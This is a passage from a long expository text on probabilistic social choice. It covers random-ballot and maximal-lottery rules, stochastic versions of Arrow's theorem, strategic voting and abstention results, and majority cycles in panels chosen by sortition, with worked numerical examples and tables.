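Suppose only voter 1 prefers x1 to y1, only voter 2 prefers x2 to y2, and only voter 3 prefers x3 to y3. Suppose also that all three voters rank each y above every x with a different number. Under the rule with even odds, x1 should be above y1 with probability 1/2, and likewise for the other two pairs. But a ranking that respects unanimity cannot have both x1 above y1 and x2 above y2, because it would then contain a cycle, with x1 above y1, y1 above x2, x2 above y2, and y2 above x1. The same is true of any two of the pairs, so at most one of the three events can happen in any draw. Their probabilities can therefore sum to at most 1, but the rule makes them sum to 3/2.

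The same construction works if we divide the electorate into any three coalitions and use them in place of the three voters. Their powers sum to at most 1 by this argument and to at least 1 by subadditivity, so they sum to exactly 1. The powers of the third coalition and of everyone outside it also sum to 1, because the group ranks each pair one way or the other. Hence the combined power of the first two coalitions equals the sum of their separate powers.

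Additivity allows unequal weights. One voter may have a weight of 1, making that voter Arrow's dictator, and the weights must be equal only if we also require the rule to treat voters alike. *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference* (Nandeibam 2003) derives additive power without the Pareto condition. It assumes instead that the rule does not impose a result regardless of the ballots and that it responds to increased support in the right direction. These conditions resemble the assumptions Arrow started from in 1950, so the result brings the random theory closer to the original theorem.

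### From pairs to whole menus

In Arrow's setting, the group's choices from pairs form a ranking, which determines its choice from any larger menu. When choices are random, the odds for each pair no longer determine the odds for a larger menu. For example, suppose half the voters in one electorate rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, while in a second electorate half rank a, c, b and half b, c, a. Every pair splits the voters evenly in both electorates, so the random ballot gives the same odds for each pair. But when all three alternatives are available, it chooses between a and c in the first electorate and between a and b in the second.

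Pattanaik and Peleg (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, therefore looked at choices from menus of any size. Their rules assign a lottery to each combination of a menu and a profile, and the group need not have a ranking at all. They imposed three conditions:

- IIA for menus: if the voters' rankings of the alternatives on a menu stay the same, so does the lottery for that menu.
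- Ex post Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y and x is on the menu, y has no chance.
- Regularity: adding an alternative to the menu never raises the chance of one that was already there.

Regularity is the random version of a familiar idea about rational choice. Someone who chooses chicken over fish should not switch to fish when soup is added to the menu. The random ballot satisfies regularity because adding an alternative can take first places away from the others but cannot give them any. In the five-voter example, adding c lowers a's chance from 3/5 to 2/5 and leaves b's at 2/5.

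Other rules violate regularity. Suppose all voters rank a, b, c in that order, and the group draws the winner with probabilities proportional to Borda points. With only a and b on the menu, a wins for certain. Sprumont points out that adding c gives b a 1/3 chance, though everyone still prefers a to b. Maximal lotteries also violate regularity. In the running example, a is certain to win against b alone because three of the five voters prefer it, but with c on the menu the maximal lottery gives b a 1/5 chance.

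Pattanaik and Peleg proved that, with at least four alternatives and voters who are never indifferent between any two, any rule that meets their conditions is a weighted random dictatorship on every menu smaller than the complete set. Each voter has a weight that is the same for all these menus and all preference profiles, and an alternative's probability of being chosen is the total weight of the voters who rank it highest on the menu.

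The complete set is an exception because two profiles that agree on every alternative are the same profile, so IIA only requires the rule to give the same lottery for the same ballots. Regularity still limits the lottery over the complete set, and Pattanaik and Peleg showed that it determines that lottery if there are at least two more alternatives than voters.

With five voters and seven alternatives, at least two alternatives are nobody's favourite. For any alternative x, we can remove one of these two without removing x. On the smaller menu, x's chance is the weight of the voters who rank it first, and restoring the seventh alternative cannot raise that chance. So on the full menu, each alternative's chance is at most the weight of the voters who rank it first. These weights sum to 1, as do the chances, so each chance must equal the corresponding weight. In a public election with thousands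 of voters and six candidates, this argument does not apply, and the theorem does not fully determine the chances when all six are standing.

Nandeibam examined whether the result still holds when voters may be indifferent between alternatives. In *Coalitional Power Structure in Stochastic Social Choice Functions* (1994), he found that each coalition still has a definite weight. For each profile and each menu smaller than the complete set of alternatives, the electorate divides into coalitions, and each coalition's weight is the probability of choosing an alternative that at least one of its members likes best. *A note on the structure of stochastic social choice functions* (2008) sharpened this by showing that, with a weak form of the Pareto condition, the rule is essentially a weak random dictatorship. Roughly, a voter is drawn with fixed probabilities and the outcome is one of that voter's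 favourites, though the theorem does not determine which. Random serial dictatorship fits this description, since the first voter in the order removes everything except their favourites.

Letting the group declare ties does not help much either. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social Choice* (2003) covers rules that randomly draw a set of equally acceptable alternatives instead of a single winner. Coalitions again have additive weights. When some alternatives are left off the menu, the group declares a tie between two alternatives only if at least one voter has both among their favourites.

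These results are also linked to Gibbard's 1977 theorem on strategyproof rules. In *Note On Randomized Social Choice And Random Dictatorships*, Nandeibam replaced IIA with strategyproofness, which requires that voters never gain by lying about their preferences, and again arrived at random dictatorships, this time with only three alternatives and any number of voters.

### A stricter standard brings back the dictator

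Regularity allows the odds between two alternatives to change when a third becomes available, but a condition the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed for individual choice forbids this. If someone is twice as likely to choose x as y when only those two are available, they must be twice as likely to choose x as y from any larger menu. The condition applies only where no choice between two alternatives on the menu is certain.

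Pattanaik and Barrett (1985/86), in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, required both the voters' and the group's choices to satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity. Voters in their model may be undecided. For example, one might choose x over y with probability 0.7. IIA here means that the group's probability of choosing x over y depends only on the voters' probabilities for that pair. Unanimity means that, for any number t, if every voter chooses x over y with probability at least t, then so does the group.

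With at least three alternatives and two voters, only dictatorships satisfy these conditions. The group's probabilities match one particular voter's on every menu, whatever the other voters' probabilities are. The group's choice can still be random, but only when the dictator's own choice is random.

The random ballot avoids this result because it breaks Luce's axiom. In the running example, the odds of a to b are 2 to 2 with c on the menu. Without c, the fifth voter's ballot counts for a, and the odds become 3 to 2. Changing the lottery over all three alternatives would not repair the rule. The pairwise odds are 3 to 2 for a over b and 4 to 1 for b over c, so Luce's axiom would require odds of 6 to 1 for a over c, but the ballots give odds of 2 to 3.

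Luce's axiom and regularity together restore a form of transitivity. If the group chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, it must choose a over c at least half the time. This rules out majority cycles, so Arrow's method of shrinking a coalition works again.

Pattanaik and Barrett begin with a smallest coalition that can keep the group at even odds between x and y when its members are evenly undecided and everyone else is certain to choose y. They pick one member, h, and construct a profile in which preferences between x and y are unchanged, so the group is still at even odds on that pair. The members other than h are also undecided between x and z, while h and the outsiders are certain to choose z over x. Without h the coalition is too small to keep the group at even odds, so the group chooses z over x more than half the time. By transitivity it must choose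 z over y at least half the time. Yet h is undecided between z and y, and all the other voters are certain to choose y. So h alone can keep the group at even odds, and the rest of the proof extends this power to all other probabilities.

This proof relies on voters being certain of their choices. If everyone's probabilities were strictly between 0 and 1, the group could satisfy all the conditions without a dictator by taking the geometric mean of the voters' odds. For example, if two voters' odds for x over y were 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, the group's odds would be 2 to 1. The method fails when one voter is certain to choose x and another is certain to choose y, because the mean is then undefined. Arrow's voters are certain about every pair they do not rank as tied, so this happens whenever two of them rank a pair in opposite orders.

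A more serious difficulty is whether a group should satisfy Luce's axiom at all. Suppose half of a town wants a park and half wants a library, so a random ballot gives each a chance of 1/2. The council then adds a second design for the park that differs only in the colour of the benches. If the park's supporters divide evenly between the designs, the random ballot gives each design 1/4 and the library still has 1/2. If the two designs would also be equally likely in a choice between only them, Luce's axiom would require 1/3 for each of the three options, so the library's chance would fall even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

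Pattanaik and Barrett acknowledge that examples and experiments count against the axiom as a description of how individuals choose. They defend it mainly as a standard of rationality for the group. But near-copies of an option are a problem for groups too, and arguably a worse one, because whoever draws up the menu can add them on purpose.

### Knowing only the pairwise vote shares

All the theorems so far let the rule use the voters' complete rankings, but in practice a group may know less. Sprumont considers a group that votes secretly on one pair of alternatives at a time, as in a series of referendums. The group learns how many voters prefer a to b, but not how the same people voted on b and c. He asks how the group should choose from larger menus if it chooses each alternative in a pair with probability equal to its share of the vote.

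In the running example, the shares are enough to run a random ballot. They sum to 2, the upper limit of the triangle condition, so every voter must agree with exactly two of the statements that a is above b, b above c, and c above a. That leaves only the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two fifths of the voters put a above c, so they must have the ranking a, b, c. Similar reasoning gives two fifths for b, c, a and one fifth for c, a, b, which are the shares on the original ballots.

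Usually the shares are less informative. With three alternatives, several different electorates could have produced the same shares whenever those shares sum to more than 1 and less than 2 and no vote is unanimous. The two evenly divided electorates described above are an example. Any shares that transitive voters could produce still fit at least one lottery over rankings, and Sprumont shows that one can choose such a lottery without favouring any alternative. But there are many ways to do so, and none has every property one might want.

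It is natural to require that when two districts of equal size merge, the merged electorate uses each district's lottery with probability 1/2. Suppose all the voters in one district rank a, b, c and all those in the other rank c, b, a. Each district would choose its favourite, so the merged electorate should choose a or c with equal probability. Now suppose one district unanimously ranks a, c, b and the other b, c, a. The merged electorate should then choose a or b with equal probability. But the pairwise shares after the merger are the same in both cases, so a rule that depends only on those shares must give the same lottery for both and cannot meet the requirement.

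With four or more alternatives, regularity and IIA also become incompatible. Sprumont's proof uses an electorate that is evenly divided on every pair among a, b and c, while 90 per cent prefer d to b, 90 per cent prefer d to c, and 60 per cent prefer a to d. When all four are available, regularity limits b and c to a chance of 0.1 each and d to 0.4, so a must have at least 0.4. Removing d cannot reduce a's chance, so a also has at least 0.4 when only a, b and c are available.

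In a second electorate, b takes the place of a, and in a third, c does. All three electorates are evenly divided on a, b and c, so IIA requires the same lottery over those alternatives in each. That lottery would have to give each alternative a probability of at least 0.4, which is impossible because the total would be at least 1.2.

Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem explains the conflict. Its conditions already force a random dictatorship on the smaller menus, and the pairwise shares do not show how many voters rank each alternative first. Sprumont gives two electorates of ten voters with identical pairwise shares. On one menu of three alternatives, the random ballot selects them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in one electorate and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other.

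The problem disappears if the possible rankings are suitably restricted. With three alternatives, the pairwise shares determine all the chances if preferences are single-peaked along a common line. For more alternatives, Sprumont describes a wider class in which one can build each ranking from the bottom up by repeatedly choosing between two candidates for the next-lowest place. With four alternatives, such a class contains 8 of the 24 possible rankings. Within it, the random ballot's chances depend only on the pairwise shares, even if those shares do not determine how many voters have each ranking.

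### Is a random dictatorship an impossibility?

The table sets out the theorems beside Arrow's. The last column but one gives the smallest number of alternatives for which each result holds.

| Theorem | Standard of consistency | Other conditions | Alternatives | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | One transitive ranking | Pareto, IIA | 3 | One dictator |
| Barberà and Sonnenschein | A transitive ranking drawn by lot | Pareto, IIA for pairs | 3 | Fixed, subadditive power over pairs |
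| McLennan | A transitive ranking drawn by lot | Pareto, IIA for pairs | 6 | A weight for each voter, over pairs |
| Pattanaik and Peleg | Regularity | Ex post Pareto, IIA for menus | 4 | Weighted random dictatorship, except on the complete set |
| Pattanaik and Barrett | Regularity and Luce's axiom | Unanimity, IIA for pairs | 3 | One dictator |
| Sprumont | Regularity | IIA, choices from pairs in proportion to votes, only pairwise shares known | 4 | No rule |

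Pattanaik and Peleg do not call their theorem an impossibility result. They think a random dictatorship lacks the faults of an ordinary dictatorship and has features that fit our sense of fairness, such as giving each person's preferences an equal chance of prevailing. Arrow's original conditions leave only rules that nobody would accept. On this reading, allowing chance turns his theorem into an argument for random dictatorship, because the random versions of his conditions leave a family of rules that includes at least one fair one.

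One can also read the same theorem as a new form of Arrow's impossibility result. Pattanaik and Peleg mention other random rules they find appealing, including some that award points for each place on a ballot and some that award points for support in pairwise contests. Their conditions exclude all of these except the version that counts only first places. For any given menu smaller than the complete set, voters' second choices cannot matter. The conditions even allow Arrow's dictator, who is a voter with all the weight.

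This second reading seems right about the conditions but too harsh about the outcome. IIA, the Pareto condition and regularity still prevent a group from weighing its members' preferences against one another in any subtle way, but the group can now treat its members equally, which Arrow's theorem ruled out. Under Luce's axiom equal treatment is lost again, which makes the case for calling the result an impossibility much stronger, but the axiom is also much harder to defend.

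The standard of consistency also matters when choices involve no chance. In *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) let each voter and the group pick one or more acceptable alternatives from every menu. Whether the group accepts an alternative from a menu may depend only on which voters accept it from that menu. One standard, expansion, requires an alternative that is acceptable on two menus to be acceptable on the combined menu. With at least four alternatives, this standard alone produces a dictator on every menu except the complete set. Contraction, the counterpart of regularity, requires an acceptable alternative to remain acceptable when other alternatives are removed from the menu. It still permits certain quota rules, under which the group accepts an alternative when enough voters do.

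A group that chooses at random and wants to give weight to compromises or majorities has to drop one of Pattanaik and Peleg's conditions. Maximal lotteries violate regularity. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) justifies maximal lotteries with a version of Arrow's conditions in which the group compares whole lotteries instead of single alternatives.

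## Maximal lotteries: drawing lots only when no option beats all others

A random ballot can fail to select an alternative that beats every other one head to head. A maximal lottery selects such an alternative when there is one, and otherwise draws lots with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities. As Brandt recounts, Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984, and scholars in several fields later rediscovered it.

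### Majority margins as a game

The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The matrix of majority margins lists the margin for every pair of alternatives. In the matrix for the running example's five voters, each entry is the margin of the row's alternative over the column's.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
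| b | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| c | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |

In a game between two players, each secretly names an alternative, and the player whose alternative loses the head-to-head vote pays the other the majority margin. If one names b and the other c, the player who named c pays 3. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Naming the same alternative every time would be a mistake here, because an opponent who noticed could name the one that beats it. Choosing at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, is safer.

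A maximal lottery is a mixed strategy that never loses on average, whichever alternative the opponent names. If M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, a lottery p is maximal when the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all alternatives x is at least zero for every alternative y.

Every profile has at least one maximal lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that in any zero-sum game with finitely many options, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold them. Both players in this game have the same options and face the same payoffs, so this shared value must be zero.

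In a three-way cycle, we can find the lottery by giving each alternative a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Since b beats c by 3, while a beats b and c beats a by 1 each, the probabilities are 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for c. To check this, we calculate the expected margin against each alternative:

- Against a: 1/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × 1 = 0.
- Against b: 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−3) = 0.
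- Against c: 3/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × 3 = 0.

The random ballot does worse on this test.

| Lottery | a | b | c | Margin against a | Margin against b | Margin against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random ballot | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | −1/5 | −1/5 | 4/5 |

Choosing either *a* or *b* for certain would beat the random ballot by an average of a fifth of a vote. Nothing beats the maximal lottery, but in this example it only ties with each alternative. After the draw, a majority will still want a different result.

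If the fifth voter switches to a, b, c, a becomes a Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery now selects a with certainty, while the random ballot still gives b a 2/5 chance. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery. Otherwise there may be several. For example, if two alternatives tie, every lottery between them is maximal.

How often a group would need to draw lots depends on the number of alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters and a preference model common in political science. There was a Condorcet winner 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives, but only 59 per cent with 50.

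### Arrow's conditions when the group compares lotteries

The random versions of Arrow's theorem in the previous section concern a group that chooses at random. We can also ask whether the group can have consistent preferences over lotteries, based on its members' preferences over them. This might seem easier than Arrow's original problem, because preferences over lotteries contain more information than rankings of the options. For example, someone who prefers b for certain to an even lottery between a and c reveals something about how good b is relative to the other two.

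The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that this information would not help. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved him right in 1977, and Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that one of their technical assumptions was unnecessary. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) states the result for at least four alternatives. If the voters and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, the Pareto condition and IIA again force a dictator. Here IIA means that the group's preferences among lotteries over a set of alternatives depend only on the voters' preferences among those lotteries.

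Suppose the group scales each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Brandl and Brandt give an example with two voters. The first assigns 1, 0 and 0 to a, b and c, and the second assigns 1/3, 1 and 0. The totals for a and b are 4/3 and 1, so the group prefers a. If the first voter's utility for b rises to 1/2, b's total becomes 3/2 and the group prefers b, though neither voter has changed which of the two they prefer. When only a and b are available, a voter's choices between lotteries show which one the voter prefers but not by how much. Measuring the strength of that preference requires a comparison with c, and under IIA, the group must ignore c when ranking a and b.

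Brandl and Brandt therefore dropped expected utility. In their theory, a voter compares two lotteries by imagining one independent draw from each, and prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. A voter who ranks a above b and b above c prefers a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c to having b for certain, however bad c is, because the lottery gives a better result than b two times out of three.

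An example with two voters shows why strength of preference causes trouble. Suppose one ranks a, b, c, the other ranks c, b, a, and everyone else is indifferent. If the two voters like b nearly as much as their favourite, then under expected utility both prefer b to an even lottery between a and c. By the Pareto condition, the group must also prefer b to the lottery.

But the two voters disagree about every pair of alternatives, so a group that treats them equally must be indifferent about each pair. If it sided with the first voter on one pair, then by a version of Arrow's spreading argument that voter would prevail on every pair, and swapping the two ballots would change the result. Brandl and Brandt also assume that a group indifferent between b and each of a and c is indifferent between b and any lottery over a and c. The group must therefore both prefer b to the even lottery and be indifferent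 between them. This contradiction disappears if voters care only about which lottery is more likely to give the better result, because both voters are then indifferent between b and the even lottery.

Brandl and Brandt proved that if voters may rank at least four alternatives in any order, a group can combine equal treatment, the Pareto condition and IIA only when its members compare lotteries in this way. With at least five alternatives, exactly one rule then meets all three conditions. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer an outcome drawn from p to one drawn from q than to prefer q's outcome to p's. Equivalently, p has a positive expected majority margin over q, so the group's most preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

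The weakest part of this result is its assumption that voters compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people did this. But anyone who always did so would give up a safe second choice for a 51 per cent chance of something slightly better and a 49 per cent chance of disaster. It is hard to believe that most people would do that when the stakes are high.

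The theorem also applies when a group divides something instead of drawing lots. In one of Brandl and Brandt's examples, 100 delegates consider four proposals for a national budget.

| Number of delegates | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The rule combines the three proposed budgets with weights of 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. Education would get 40 per cent of the budget under A, 30 per cent under B and 20 per cent under C, so it gets 25 per cent of the combined budget. This requires no draw, but the delegates have to evaluate mixed budgets in the same way as lotteries, which rules out diminishing returns to spending on a department.

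### Cyclic preferences with a best choice

The price of this result is Arrow's requirement that the group's preferences form a ranking. In the running example, the group still prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Even a single voter can have cyclic preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone ranks a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
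- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

This voter prefers p to q, because c is better than q's result with probability 3/5. The voter narrowly prefers q to r, because q gives the better result with probability 2/5 and r with probability 9/25. But the voter also prefers r to p, because r gives b with probability 3/5. If every voter has these preferences, the group must have them too under the Pareto condition.

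A cycle usually leaves a group with no best choice, but here the minimax theorem guarantees one if the group can also choose mixtures of the options on its menu. In the example, the best mixture uses p with probability 1/11 and q and r with probability 5/11 each. Without mixtures, relaxing transitivity helped much less, as the oligarchies in Gibbard's 1969 theorem showed.

Arrow had seen this possibility in his 1951 book. In a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote, he observed that a group choosing between two alternatives could also consider any lottery over them, and that his paradox "might be resolved by such a broader concept of rationality". Maximal lotteries are enough for a group that only has to make a choice and may draw lots or divide the result, but a group that needs a ranking, or that may do neither, still faces the cycle.

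The group's choices are also less stable than they would be if they followed a ranking. Removing an alternative that has a chance of winning can greatly change the odds among the others, although removing one that has no chance leaves a maximal lottery unchanged.

### Merged electorates and cloned options

Another argument for maximal lotteries requires no assumption about how voters compare lotteries. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues start from two requirements. The first is that if two electorates would choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they merge. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because majority margins add up, so if nothing beats a lottery in either electorate, nothing can beat it in the combined one.

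The second requirement concerns clones, alternatives that appear next to each other on every ballot. Suppose c in the running example comes in two versions, c1 and c2, and three of the five voters prefer c1. Splitting c should not affect the chances of a and b. The two versions should also share c's 1/5 chance in the same proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Under a maximal lottery, c1 gets the whole 1/5 because the majority prefers it. A random ballot also leaves the chances of a and b unchanged, but it gives the 1/5 to whichever version the fifth voter prefers, even if that is c2.

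Brandl and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only random rule that meets both requirements. No fixed rule can meet both unless it leaves ties in a great many profiles. A fixed rule can't even meet the requirement about merging while always electing a Condorcet winner, and with three alternatives this conflict appears in electorates of at most nine voters.

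The original proof described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the result to electorates with a definite number of voters. The theorem still needs an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. If their number is fixed at five or more, other rules can also meet both requirements while sometimes allowing lotteries that are only approximately maximal.

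### Voters who stay at home

Fixed rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can also give a voter a better result for not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every such rule sometimes does this when there are at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters. Later work reduced the number of voters to 12.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, showed that under maximal lotteries no voter does better by staying at home, if voters prefer the lottery more likely to give the better result. Let p be the maximal lottery when a certain voter takes part, and q the maximal lottery when that voter stays at home. Then q does not beat p when all the ballots are counted, and p does not beat q when this voter's ballot is left out. Since only that ballot differs, the voter cannot prefer q to p.

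This protection is weaker for voters who care about expected utility. According to a theorem in Brandt's survey, under any random rule that always elects Condorcet winners, a voter with certain utilities can sometimes gain expected utility by abstaining.

### Manipulation

Unlike the random ballot, maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. The running example shows this, as Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) point out in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*. Suppose one of the two voters who rank b, c, a reports c, a, b instead. Then a beats b by 3 and the other two margins are 1, so the maximal lottery gives c a 3/5 chance and a and b 1/5 each. The lie moves a 2/5 chance from the voter's last choice, a, to their second choice, c, so the voter gains whatever their utilities are.

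Manipulation is harder when there is a Condorcet winner, because no voter can then lie to get a lottery that is more likely to give them a better result than a worse one. A voter who strongly prefers one option may still gain in expected utility by lying to create a cycle that gives that option some chance of winning.

Other rules can't do much better. Brandt and colleagues proved three impossibility results for voters who prefer the lottery more likely to give the better result. All three require at least four alternatives:

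- If the number of voters is odd and at least five, no strategyproof rule always elects a Condorcet winner.
- With at least three voters, except for electorates of exactly four or six, no strategyproof rule treats voters and alternatives equally and is also efficient. Efficient means that no other lottery is better for some voters and worse for none.
- No efficient rule that treats voters and alternatives equally always makes voting strictly better than abstaining whenever a voter could be better off.

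The proof of the third result uses an electorate of ten voters. Six rank a first, each with a different order of b, c and d below it. Two rank b first and a second, and two rank c first and a second. The voters in each of these pairs put the remaining two alternatives in opposite orders. Since b and c are in symmetrical positions, they must have equal chances. Efficiency then requires the rule to choose a with certainty.

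An eleventh voter arrives with the ranking d, a, b, c. To make voting worthwhile for this voter, the rule must now give d a higher chance than b and c combined. Then a twelfth voter arrives with the ranking d, a, c, b. This makes b, c and d symmetrical, and efficiency again requires the rule to choose a for certain. But the twelfth voter preferred the earlier lottery, which gave d a chance, and would have done better by not voting.

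The random ballot rewards every voter for taking part and is strategyproof, but it is inefficient in the sense used here. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. Under the random ballot, a wins with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Choosing a for certain would be better for the first three voters. The other two would be indifferent, because the random ballot gives each of them equal chances of a result better than a and a result worse than a.

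With only three alternatives, a rule can be both strategyproof and efficient for voters with these preferences. If there are no tied majorities, the Condorcet rule has both properties. It chooses the alternative that beats all others, or gives every alternative an equal chance if there is none. Under this rule, the two voters in the running example who rank b, c, a could not gain by lying.

### Minorities

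Maximal lotteries also give up the random ballot's protection for minorities. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) includes an example in which 600 of 900 voters rank the first alternative at the top and the other 300 rank it last. The first alternative is a Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery is certain to choose it. Under a random ballot, the 300 would have a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, the second alternative.

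There is a case for accepting this. Brandt considers three voters, two of whom prefer a to b and one of whom prefers b to a. Voters' average chance of getting their preferred option is 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 if a ballot is drawn at random. However, majority rule reduces the third voter's chance from 1/3 to zero. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) notes that maximal lotteries fail fair welfare share, which guarantees each of n voters at least 1/n of the utility they would get from their best outcome.

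The loss matters more when the same people vote repeatedly. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest that co-workers could use maximal lotteries to decide where to have lunch each day. If three of five colleagues always prefer the same restaurant to all others, all five will eat there every day.

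## Why Arrow's theorem applies again inside a panel chosen by lot

Unlike random ballots and maximal lotteries, which use chance to help choose the outcome, sortition uses it only to choose who will decide. The people drawn still have to combine their rankings.

### The panel is a small electorate

Suppose an official draws a panel of two or more people, who must rank three or more alternatives. The panel's rule for combining its members' rankings is a social welfare function for a small electorate, and Arrow's theorem applies however the electorate was chosen. If the rule always gives a transitive ranking and meets the Pareto condition and IIA, one member is a dictator.

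Before the draw, nobody knows who that member will be. The whole procedure is therefore a random ballot, in which each citizen's weight is their chance of becoming the panel's dictator. Suppose there are five citizens, and a panel of three always adopts its oldest member's ranking and ignores the other two. There are ten possible panels. The oldest citizen decides for six of them, the second oldest for three, the third oldest for one, and the two youngest for none, so the weights are 6/10, 3/10, 1/10, 0 and 0. If the panel instead adopts the ranking of whoever was drawn first, every citizen has a weight of 1/5, and the result is an ordinary random ballot.

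A panel that wants all its members to count must give up one of Arrow's conditions, like any other group. *Public Choice Defended* mentions restricting who takes part as one way to avoid cycles. Sortition restricts participation, but Arrow's theorem holds even for two voters, so only a panel of one avoids it. A panel could also draw lots among the alternatives, but then the random versions of Arrow's conditions apply, and satisfying them usually means drawing one member's ballot.

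Amar writes that lottery voting cures the paradoxes of collective choice, but also that the legislature it elects would use majority rule. The lot removes the paradoxes from each district's choice of a representative, but Arrow's theorem applies again inside the legislature, where the paradoxes can reappear when representatives vote on three versions of a bill.

### A population split three ways

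Suppose a third of a large population ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, a third ranks *b* over *c* over *a*, and a third ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. An official draws a panel with an odd number of members, who compare the alternatives two at a time by majority vote.

Only members with the ranking b, c, a prefer b to a, so the panel prefers a to b unless those members hold a majority of the seats. For the same reason, it prefers b to c unless the members with the ranking c, a, b hold a majority, and c to a unless those with the ranking a, b, c do. If one ranking has a majority of the seats, the panel as a whole has that ranking. Otherwise it has a majority cycle.

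A panel of one never has a cycle. A panel of three has one when its members all have different rankings, which happens in 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations (2/9). With five members the probability is 90/243, or about 37 per cent. With 99 members it is over 99 per cent, because a group that makes up a third of the population hardly ever gets more than half of so many seats.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that, for a panel of any given size, no other population makes a Condorcet winner less likely than this one. If a majority of members share a favourite, that favourite is a Condorcet winner, and such a majority is least likely when the population's first choices are evenly divided. In this population, a panel has a Condorcet winner only if a majority of its members share a favourite.

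The result also covers more than three alternatives. With m alternatives, the worst population is evenly divided among m rankings, each formed by moving the previous ranking's top alternative to the bottom. For a panel of three drawn from this population, the probability of having no Condorcet winner rises from 0.22 with three alternatives to 0.48 with five and 0.72 with ten.

Populations like these are rare. If all six rankings of three alternatives are equally common, a panel of three has a cycle in 12 of 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent. For very large panels, the figure approaches the 8.8 per cent that Mossel gives for large electorates.

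The cycles can also be detected from the probabilities before anyone is drawn. In the population split three ways, two thirds of the people prefer a to b. A panel of three prefers a to b if at least two of its members do, which has probability 8/27 + 12/27 = 20/27. The probability is the same for b over c and for c over a. The three probabilities sum to 20/9, but for any lottery over transitive rankings the sum is at most 2, so no such lottery could produce them.

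A panel with a transitive ranking agrees with two of the three statements here, and a panel with a cycle agrees with all three, so their probabilities add up to 2 plus the probability of a cycle. A random ballot gives each statement a probability of 2/3, which makes the sum 2, the most it can be without cycles. Majority voting in the panel raises each probability above 2/3 and therefore the sum above 2.

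### What a larger panel gains

The same exaggeration makes panels useful for yes-or-no questions. If 60 per cent of the population supports a proposal, a random ballot adopts it with probability 0.6. A panel of three adopts it with probability 0.648, and a panel of 101 with probability about 0.98.

The table compares these figures with the chance of a cycle in two populations. In the first, 60 per cent of people rank a, b, c in that order and 20 per cent hold each of the other two rankings, so a is the Condorcet winner. The second is split equally among the three rankings.

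| Members | Proposal with 60 per cent support passes | Cycle, rankings held by 60, 20 and 20 per cent | Cycle, rankings held by a third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | over 0.99 |

A small panel can have a cycle even when the population has none. In the third column, the chance of a cycle rises at first, because a single ballot cannot produce a cycle but a few together can, and then falls as the panel grows more like the population. With enough members, a panel almost always has the same majorities as the population, provided that people are not split exactly evenly on any pair of alternatives, so it has a Condorcet winner if the population has one and a cycle if the population has a cycle.

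The number of members a panel needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) measure how bad a yes-or-no decision is by the number of people who wanted the opposite. They then look for the population in which a random panel does worst compared with a vote of everybody.

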